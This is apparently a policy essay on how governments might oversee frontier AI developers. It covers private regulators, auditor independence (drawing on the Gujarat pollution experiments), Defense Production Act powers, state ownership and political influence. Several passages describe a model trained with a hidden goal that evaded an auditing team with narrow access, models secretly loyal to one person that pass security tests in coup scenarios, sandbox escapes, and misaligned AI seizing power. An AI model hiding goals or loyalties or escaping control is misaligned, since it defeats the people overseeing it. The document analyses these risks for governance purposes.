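SB 813 began as a version of a more ambitious idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation. It would work as follows:

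1. The government sets an outcome, for example a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the outcome.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

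The theory answers Bremmer's objection that rules for AI go out of date too quickly. Private regulators could change their tests as models change and pay salaries high enough to attract experts. Officials would need to decide only what level of risk is acceptable and whether companies meet it.

The 2025 draft of SB 813, preserved in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), followed this plan closely. The attorney general would have approved private regulators for renewable three-year terms, and they could have certified a model as safe and later withdrawn the certificate. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature removed certification and the legal presumption before it passed the bill. Hadfield was also one of the four experts consulted on the November proposals,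 which keep private inspectors but give the state closer control over them.

The main weakness of a regulatory market is that a company can shop for a lenient regulator. Even if no one offers a bribe, a private regulator that finds too many faults loses clients to one that finds fewer. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR is a non-profit that depends on developers for access, and a business that also depended on them for income would have more to lose.

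Companies can shop for a regulator among public agencies too. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. Fee funding becomes a problem when a company can take its fees to another regulator. Fees alone are not the problem, since the Comptroller of the Currency also relies on them.

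Clark and Hadfield's safeguard is that the government can withdraw a private regulator's licence when outcomes are poor. This works for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but works badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a lax regulator lets its clients run a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a strict one keeps the risk at 0.2 per cent. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is about 90 per cent under the lax regulator and 99 per cent under the strict one, so the government would probably see no difference between them. It could count near misses instead, such as agents that escape from their sandboxes, but it would then rely on private regulators and their clients to report events that make both look bad.

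### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on firms that choose their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years.

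The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of the plants in the new system, while the rest continued as before. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- Plants no longer chose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
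- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard.

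The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the better reporting there cannot be explained by honest firms being more willing to join. It is harder to tell which change mattered most, because the new system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that adopted only one of them could not count on the same result.

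*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a later experiment by the same four economists, who doubled the rate at which Gujarat's own inspectors visited some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the inspectors had already been using their judgement to find the worst offenders. Random selection is therefore a good way to decide who inspects a company, but inspectors' judgement is a better guide to where they should look.

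### What carries over to AI

The incentive carries over most clearly, because an AI auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client that pollution auditors in Gujarat had. The harm may be subtler, since nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results as those auditors did. Soft pressure is more likely to affect which tests an evaluator proposes, how it words an alarming finding and whether it insists on publishing.

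Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators at a fixed rate. This would also give small non-profit evaluators a steadier income than donations and free credits do.

Random assignment would be harder because there are so few developers and evaluators. If three evaluators were qualified to inspect any frontier developer, a company would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one two years running. Evaluators would expect to deal with every company again soon, perhaps as an employer. They also specialise, so an expert in biological weapons may not be able to assess a model's hacking skills. Licensing can exclude unqualified inspectors but doesn't train new ones, and a demanding licence would shrink the pool at first.

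The deepest problem is checking an evaluator's results by repeating the measurement. A pollution inspector measures a physical quantity against a legal limit, and another inspector can repeat the measurement the next day with the same instrument. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for most dangers, and the same model can give different results each time. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts in the long run, about one in six sets of ten attempts will contain three or fewer successes. A different score from a second evaluator therefore doesn't by itself show that the first was careless or dishonest.

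Even an accurate test score may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, said in the same report that the field hasn't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Agents that use tools and work with other agents add more sources of variation.

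The state could also check an evaluator's competence by giving it a model with a planted fault. Marks and colleagues (2025) did something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. One exercise with four teams proves little, but it suggests that an honest inspector with narrow access can miss what a better-equipped one would find. Licensing auditors therefore achieves little unless developers are also required to give them the access they need.

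### A lottery with public powers behind it

Combining the models would use scarce experts better than any one model alone. The state would license evaluators within each specialism and draw one by lot for each developer, to serve a fixed term. The developer could not refuse the evaluator without cause or extend the term. The evaluator would send the same findings to the developer and a public regulator on the same day. The developer would then have a short period to correct errors and identify trade secrets before the regulator published a summary.

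A public official, not a private evaluator, should decide what happens to a model, because the decision involves coercion and an official must give reasons and can be taken to court. A small team of permanent government examiners could follow up on the evaluators' findings, as bank supervisors do, and repeat a sample of the tests. Gujarat's plants reduced their emissions because honest reports reached a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas under the Accord an equally honest report goes to a committee of the developer's own board.

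Developers could reasonably object that an administration might send a hostile inspector to a company it dislikes, or a friendly one to an ally. Choosing inspectors by lottery is the best answer because it takes the choice away from both officials and the developer. The lottery works only if the state cannot fill the list of licensed evaluators with its supporters, so the licensing criteria should be public and rejected evaluators should be able to appeal.

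Until enough evaluators qualify, the state could ask each developer to propose two that it has not recently employed or paid, then pick one at random. The developer would still influence the choice, but an evaluator could not guarantee itself the job by pleasing the developer.

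## Should the state own or direct frontier development?

Licences and inspections leave a private company in charge of developing a model while the state checks it from outside. A government could go further and direct the work, or own the company that does it. State involvement can range from an ordinary purchase to nationalisation, in which the state takes over a whole company.

### The scale of state control

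| Arrangement | Legal basis in the United States | What the state gains | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract with conditions | Procurement law and the developer's consent | Use of the model on agreed terms | The developer can refuse |
| Compulsory order | The Defense Production Act | Priority over other customers, and perhaps different terms | Willing cooperation, and possibly a lawsuit |
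| Minority shareholding | A deal with the company, or a new statute | A share of the profits | Its neutrality as a regulator |
| Special share | An agreement with the company | A veto over a few named decisions | Some investors' confidence |
| Joint project | Contracts, with money from Congress | A say in the research, and secure facilities | Public money, and some competition between developers |
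| Nationalisation | A new statute, with compensation | Full control | The price of the company, many of its staff and an outside check |

A contract alone can involve a company deeply in government work. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The agency gets expert help without compelling anyone, but only for as long as the company agrees to provide it.

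### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War, against Anthropic. Three days later, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped that threat and chosen the supply-chain exclusion instead. There is no public record of a compulsory DPA order to any AI developer in 2026. In 2023, President Biden used only the Act's information-gathering powers, to make developers report on training and safety tests.

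*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders, and officials use it regularly. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

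Queue-jumping would not have helped Hegseth, whose department already had Claude. He wanted it without Anthropic's limits, which could have meant either of two demands:

- **Removing the limits from the contract.** The government could argue that this changes the terms of sale and leaves the product alone. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude without limits to nobody, so the government would be ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.
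- **Retraining the model to stop refusing.** This looks much more like a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if a court treated training decisions as a form of expression.

Before using Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government would struggle to show that Claude was scarce if other companies would sell Hegseth a similar model without the limits.

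The government can use the Act as a strong threat even when its legal case is weak. Because the Act has criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a developer to obey under protest and ask a court for quick relief. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the law to "extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

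A House committee voted 41–0 in April to let presidents use Title I of the Defense Production Act only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit is weaker than it looks, because presidents can easily declare national emergencies and dozens are in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September, but the administration evidently considers it still in force, since Trump invoked part of it for oil production on 22 October (*Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, The Straits Times).

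### Public shareholdings

Some governments already hold shares in frontier developers as investors, with no known control over the models. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long owned shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala helped found, joined OpenAI's funding rounds in March and November 2026, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

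The US government had no such stake by early October, though officials had discussed one for months. The talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily (Thubron, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*), while Anthropic reportedly took no part. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

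The administration has bought shares in companies in other industries. In 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of the shares, without a board seat. The Defense Department also agreed to buy $400 million of shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. The department relied on section 303 of the DPA, which allows financial incentives for industry but does not mention shares.

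Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for taking stakes in AI companies existed in June. Section 303 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) might serve for now, but the House bill would close that route for a successful developer. The bill would cap DPA holdings below 15 per cent and allow them only when a company cannot raise money privately on reasonable terms. OpenAI would probably not qualify, since it raised $11 billion in the first part of its November round.

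Congress could instead impose a tax that companies pay in shares, as two law professors have proposed. Senator Sanders's version would give the government half of each large AI company and seats on its board, according to CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. He argues that Americans could then "stop what's bad" as well as share the profits.

The two aims can conflict. OpenAI's November round valued it at about $1.25 trillion, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a stop order then cut the company's value by a tenth, the public would lose $6.25 billion on paper. If it owned half the shares, it would lose $62.5 billion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns that a government that owns a stake may care more about its investment than about the public interest. The government would also have a reason to favour its own company over competitors.

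If the purpose of state ownership is to share the profits, the state doesn't need a stake in any particular developer. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in many companies, and Anthropic is exploring payments to Americans funded by a tax on the AI sector. Either would still give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth, but not in any one company's next release.

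A golden share gives the state a veto over certain company decisions for little money. The US government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy US Steel, and can use it to block US Steel from moving its headquarters abroad, among other things. A similar share in an AI developer could prevent a sale to a foreign buyer or the transfer of model weights to another country. If the list of vetoes is short and public, the company can plan around it. But such a share offers little protection against a dangerous model developed at home by an American company.

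### Joint projects and full nationalisation

In a joint project, the state might supply a guarded site and chips while several developers lend their researchers. American nuclear weapons laboratories already work similarly, with contractors running government-owned sites. Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials make voluntary agreements with industry and gives participants some protection from antitrust law. A joint project best suits a narrow task that no company would pay for alone, such as repairing software that every power station uses. Putting all frontier research into one joint project would remove most of the competition the government relies on when a developer refuses its terms.

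Nationalising a developer would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation, which would mean roughly $1.25 trillion for OpenAI at its November valuation. Taking over Google's AI work would be even harder, because it is tied into the company's search, advertising and cloud businesses.

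### Control that grows by steps

The 2024 theory of soft nationalisation predicts that Washington will gain control over frontier developers without taking them over. It assumes that advanced AI will affect military power, so the government will want more control as models improve. According to the theory, a full takeover would be expensive, face lawsuits and weaken the private competition that produced America's lead. Officials can get most of what they want from smaller measures, which they will combine and tighten as the danger grows. They would nationalise a company only if those measures failed.

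The Cairo Review arranges the likely measures in stages, which can be compared with the events of 2026.

| Stage | Expected measures | What happened by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters | Voluntary federal testing of five developers' models, but no federal duty to report incidents |
| Conditional permission | Controls on training, release and customers | An 18-day export order and a staged launch at the government's request, but no approval of training runs |
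| Operational integration | Classified development, priority access and secure facilities | Classified use of private models, but the exclusion of one leading supplier |
| Ownership | Shares, board seats or a takeover | Talks about shares, but no known US stake |

The direction was largely as predicted, and further steps are likely. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report. Its charter includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

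But state control did not grow steadily. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting rules in 2025, and Commerce withdrew its export order. The Department of War also pushed Anthropic away rather than drawing it closer. The theory assumed that officials would choose legally workable measures. In 2026 they improvised instead, and two courts disagreed about the result.

The Cairo Review lists events that could push Washington towards a takeover, including a model with dangerous new abilities and a major development that officials learn about too late. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack came close to these, yet no takeover followed, which supports the prediction that nationalisation would be a last resort. But the theory is hard to disprove because almost any new rule can be counted as a step towards state control. A stricter test is who makes the main decisions. At the end of 2026, developers still chose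 what to train and whom to hire, and the state had only briefly decided who could use their models.

### The case for ownership and the case against

The first argument supporters of state ownership can make is security. A government could keep model weights at guarded sites and require clearances for everyone who works with them, while a company under pressure from competitors might avoid the cost. But state custody does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the government's Los Alamos laboratory, passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

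State ownership would also give authority over a powerful technology to people whom voters can remove. In practice, most of that authority would go to the president and his appointees, which creates its own dangers. Congress can limit a private developer by statute without putting the executive branch in charge of the developer's research.

A single owner could also stop the race between American developers. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its competitors, whereas a state monopoly could wait until a model was safe. But the state might not choose to wait. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both supported a slower pace, while Trump rejected the idea and said of the competition with China, "Whoever wins AI wins." If the government had owned the companies, the decision would have been Trump's. The Cairo Review also warns that China already sees closer ties between Washington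 and the developers as evidence of militarisation, so a state project could speed up the international race.

The practical case against coercion is that it may destroy what the state wants to control. A former engineer at a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, imagines how this could happen:

1. The government forces a developer to hand over its current model, which competitors overtake within months.
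2. It then demands a new version without the built-in refusals. Employees comply slowly, and a few senior researchers leave.
3. Investors see a political risk and offer less money, although the company has already promised to buy huge amounts of computing power.
4. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work. By then the best researchers and many customers have gone elsewhere.

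This thought experiment is not evidence, but its claim about staff is plausible. California generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to leave. The financial step of the argument looks weaker after 2026, because Anthropic's valuation rose during its public dispute with the government. However, that dispute never led to forced retraining, so the rise doesn't show how investors would react to the event jhallard describes. Talented scientists will also work for the state in wartime when they believe in the purpose, as they did on the atomic bomb.

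State ownership would also remove an outside check. A regulator that finds a dangerous flaw in a private company's model can publish the finding, fine the company and defend the fine in court. If the regulator's own department ran the developer, the finding would embarrass the department's leaders, and secrecy rules could keep it from anyone outside the department.

### The atomic monopoly and its end

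The United States tried public ownership of a dangerous new technology after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the nuclear programme under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could produce it. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Companies and universities still did much of the work as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

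This monopoly lasted eight years. Its supporters had hoped secrecy would keep other countries from building the bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. Meanwhile, engineers had shown that reactors could generate electricity. President Eisenhower's administration wanted private investors to pay for power stations and American companies to sell reactors abroad before foreign competitors did.

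The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore let companies own and operate reactors under a licence from the Commission. It also gave them wider access to technical information and let them patent civilian inventions. The government kept the weapons programme and, until 1964, ownership of the reactor fuel. Companies still hesitated because an accident could bankrupt them, so Congress limited their liability in 1957.

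The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics came to think that promoting it weakened the regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave licensing to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The two roles conflicted even though private companies owned the power stations. A government that owned an AI developer and also licensed its models would have a stronger conflict of interest.

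Frontier AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways that weaken the comparison. The US government had paid for the bomb, so in 1946 it already owned the plants and had no shareholders to compensate. Frontier AI began with private money and already has a large civilian market. Fissile material is also scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure it, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

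The 1954 compromise depended on separating civilian power from weapons. The separation was never perfect, because reactors can produce plutonium, but a power station is not itself a bomb. A general-purpose AI model cannot be divided in this way. The state could own specialised models trained on secret weapons data, as it owns warheads, but the general-purpose models would stay in private hands.

### China's directed model

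China directs its developers closely without owning most of them. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, officials try to move technology from civilian companies to the armed forces more quickly. The Communist Party has branches inside large companies, and developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats, an arrangement much like a special share. Some cities also invest directly in developers. Hangzhou, for example, has invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

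The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it gives Beijing little need to seize a company. Officials can allocate computing power, set standards and decide what state-owned companies buy. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military industry, unlike their American counterparts. That finding is disputed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces.

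Segal counts the stability of this relationship as an advantage over the United States. The campaign against Chinese technology companies in 2020 and 2021 is a hard test of that claim:

- In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market flotation, two days before trading was due to start. They had already approved it, but its founder, Jack Ma, had since criticised financial regulators in a speech.
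- In April 2021 the market regulator fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.
- In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after its flotation in New York.
- Later that month the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

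The Alibaba fine passes most of the five tests of predictability, since it rested on a published antitrust law and a named regulator gave reasons. The other measures do much worse. Investors in Ant and Didi had little warning, and neither company could realistically have overturned the decision in an independent court. The rules that companies had to follow were unstable even though the party remained in command throughout.

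Beijing has since tried to repair the damage. President Xi Jinping met technology founders, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law passed that year promises private companies fairer treatment. This may make another campaign less likely, but the leaders who made the promise can withdraw it, and no court can stop them.

Events in 2026 give Segal's claim some support, because foreign customers lost two American models without warning but could keep using Chinese open-weight models they had already downloaded. But an American open-weight model offers the same reliability, so that reliability does not depend on the party's relationship with Chinese developers. Beijing could also still restrict the next Chinese release.

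Stability has not given China the lead either. jhallard estimates that American developers were about seven months ahead in early 2026, although US restrictions on chip exports explain some of the gap. Chinese officials also have reason to avoid taking over developers, because the best ones need ambitious engineers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. The Cairo Review therefore expects Beijing to reserve a formal takeover for a company that has become indispensable and resists every other form of pressure.

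## What prevents the government, or a developer allied with it, from abusing these powers?

In China, no court or opposition party can stop the leadership from misusing its power over technology companies. The United States has independent courts, contested elections and fifty state governments, but these checks usually depend on someone objecting. A balance between developers and the state can fail in three ways, one of which is an alliance between them that gives neither side a reason to object.

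Officials can use their powers to license, inspect or exclude companies as tools of punishment or repression, and punishing one company is often enough to make others obey. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials can also press companies over matters unrelated to safety. In 2025 a political group funded by AI investors hired a Democratic strategist. A person familiar with Trump's thinking called the hire "a slap in the face" and said the White House had "definitely taken notice", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

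A developer can also take over influence that belongs to public institutions. This usually happens gradually, as officials who don't understand a model ask its maker what the dangers are and how to measure them. Even without bribery, the end result is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control.

A government and an AI developer that collude can help each other stay in power. The government offers contracts and protection or ignores the company's misconduct, and the company offers political support or tools for watching citizens. The closest documented example involves Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. A year earlier, after months of lobbying by Huang,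 the administration had let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. These events don't prove a bargain, but they show how closely a president and a company can become involved in each other's affairs.

### Seizing power without people

Even a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

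Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone else to help. They describe three routes:

- A political or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project secretly trains models to be loyal to him. The models pass their security tests, spread through the government and armed forces, and later act on his behalf.
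- A few people keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody can resist.

An official and a developer who worked together would be especially dangerous, because the official could supply legal authority and access to the armed forces, and the developer could supply the models.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write and enforce rules against such misuse, have their models checked for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers so that one compromised model could not control everything.

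Secret loyalties may be hard to find, especially for inspectors with as little access as the team that failed to find the hidden goal in Anthropic's exercise. A conspirator would probably also hide the loyalty more carefully than researchers setting a test would.

The argument is a forecast about AI systems much more capable than today's. Current models cannot guard a prison or control a street, and their best hacking results come from simulated networks that nobody was defending. A government would need large numbers of armed robots before it could do without soldiers, and people would probably notice the buildup. But rules about whom military AI obeys are easier to set before those robots exist than after one leader controls them.

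Anyone using AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI systems involved. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, since no human staff would be left to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one even more dangerous.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Every additional body with access to a powerful model is another target for thieves, and a system that can refuse an unlawful order may wrongly refuse a lawful one. The safeguards also depend on the consent of the company leaders and heads of government whose power they are meant to limit.

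### Political money in the 2026 elections

Developers and their investors already try to influence government by legal means. In the 2026 congressional elections they did so mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks supported opposite policies. The spending figures and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before the last races were decided.

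| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, and donors who have not been named |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

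*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that an independent tracker found a smaller total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition may matter little if the gift frees other donations for campaigning.

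Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator, who lost.

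Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, spent far more than both networks together. He spent over $445 million in the 2026 election cycle, including $205 million on a Senate campaign in Texas that still failed, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

The advertising campaign against Bores may still have frightened politicians. Shortly after it began, New York's governor was considering a weaker version of his bill, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The timing doesn't show that the advertisements were the reason, but lawmakers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI law might bring an $8 million campaign against them.

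Voters may also not know what a candidate's backers want. Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, in some cases without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

### Lobbying, staff and shared interests

Lobbying costs much less than elections. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their combined spending was less than Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Nvidia used a different accounting method.

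The companies' disclosures list the laws they discussed, but don't show which side each company took or whether it changed any clause. Anthropic named the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, the export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity they use. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and on antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

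Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said companies lobbied for supportive industrial policy as well as against regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). According to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, she also said that the industry had clearly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws, but that little else had changed in regulation. She attributes the lack of binding federal rules to lobbying, though a divided Congress and a president who dislikes regulation could also explain much of it.

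People also move between politics and the industry. Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run Leading the Future, used to work for Senator Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate. Transformer reports that a former executive of a Republican consultancy became an AI lobbyist for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Such people bring contacts and knowledge of how officials think. Their moves are weaker evidence of capture than a regulator taking a job at a company they had just inspected would be.

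Conflicts of interest are more direct when an industry figure holds public office. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that critics on the right called Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, "a representative of Big Tech". Musk ran DOGE, a government cost-cutting programme, in 2025 while he owned xAI. The AI Now Institute warned that government data available to DOGE staff could serve his businesses, though it conceded that outsiders did not know exactly what the staff were doing with the data.

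These cases support a limited version of the claim that public-private deals entrench both sides. Companies have gained access and officials have gained wealthy allies, but the 2026 elections removed many of those officials. The evidence that companies have captured a whole government is weak. The clearest known case of developers changing a federal AI rule is still the White House's agreement not to interfere with A/B testing.

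### Courts, Congress and the states

| Check | Has it worked in a documented case? |
|---|---|
| Courts | Yes, against most of the measures aimed at Anthropic |
| Congress | Partly: it has exposed official decisions but not yet reversed them |
| State governments | Yes, in OpenAI's restructuring and in state AI laws |
| Competing developers | Partly: they limit one another but did not refuse the Pentagon's terms together |
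| Employees | Yes, at Google in 2018, though other companies continued the work |
| Company structures | Mostly on paper |
| A legal duty on AI to refuse illegal orders | Only on paper |

Courts offer companies the strongest protection against government punishment, as Anthropic's early injunction showed. But the D.C. Circuit's later ruling showed that this protection can depend on which statute officials use.

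Courts are much less useful against collusion, because a company that benefits from an improper deal will not challenge it. To sue, outsiders must usually show a concrete injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Citizens who suspect that an AI system is watching them could face the same problem.

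Congress can investigate without waiting for an injured party. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. WilmerHale expects them to ask whether political or industry pressure influenced chip export licences, and how the Department of War's relationships with developers affected its purchases. They may also examine companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom. Five Democratic senators have already demanded to know why the president intervened at Nvidia.

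Such oversight doesn't have to be partisan. Lau and colleagues report that in November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

Exposing a decision doesn't reverse it, however. Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto. Officials can also resist subpoenas for a long time. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. Companies have less protection, since they can't claim executive privilege on their own behalf.

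Congress could abuse its powers too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 cycle, mainly to Republicans. A Democratic committee could use an inquiry to punish companies for their owners' politics. Publishing the scope of each inquiry and calling donors to both parties to testify would make that harder.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has sent civil demands to Anthropic and OpenAI for information on safety incidents and privacy policies, Infobae reports. The FTC can compel answers that developers would not volunteer. But Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, which weakened its independence from the White House. The president could therefore use even a justified inquiry as leverage over a company he wants something from.

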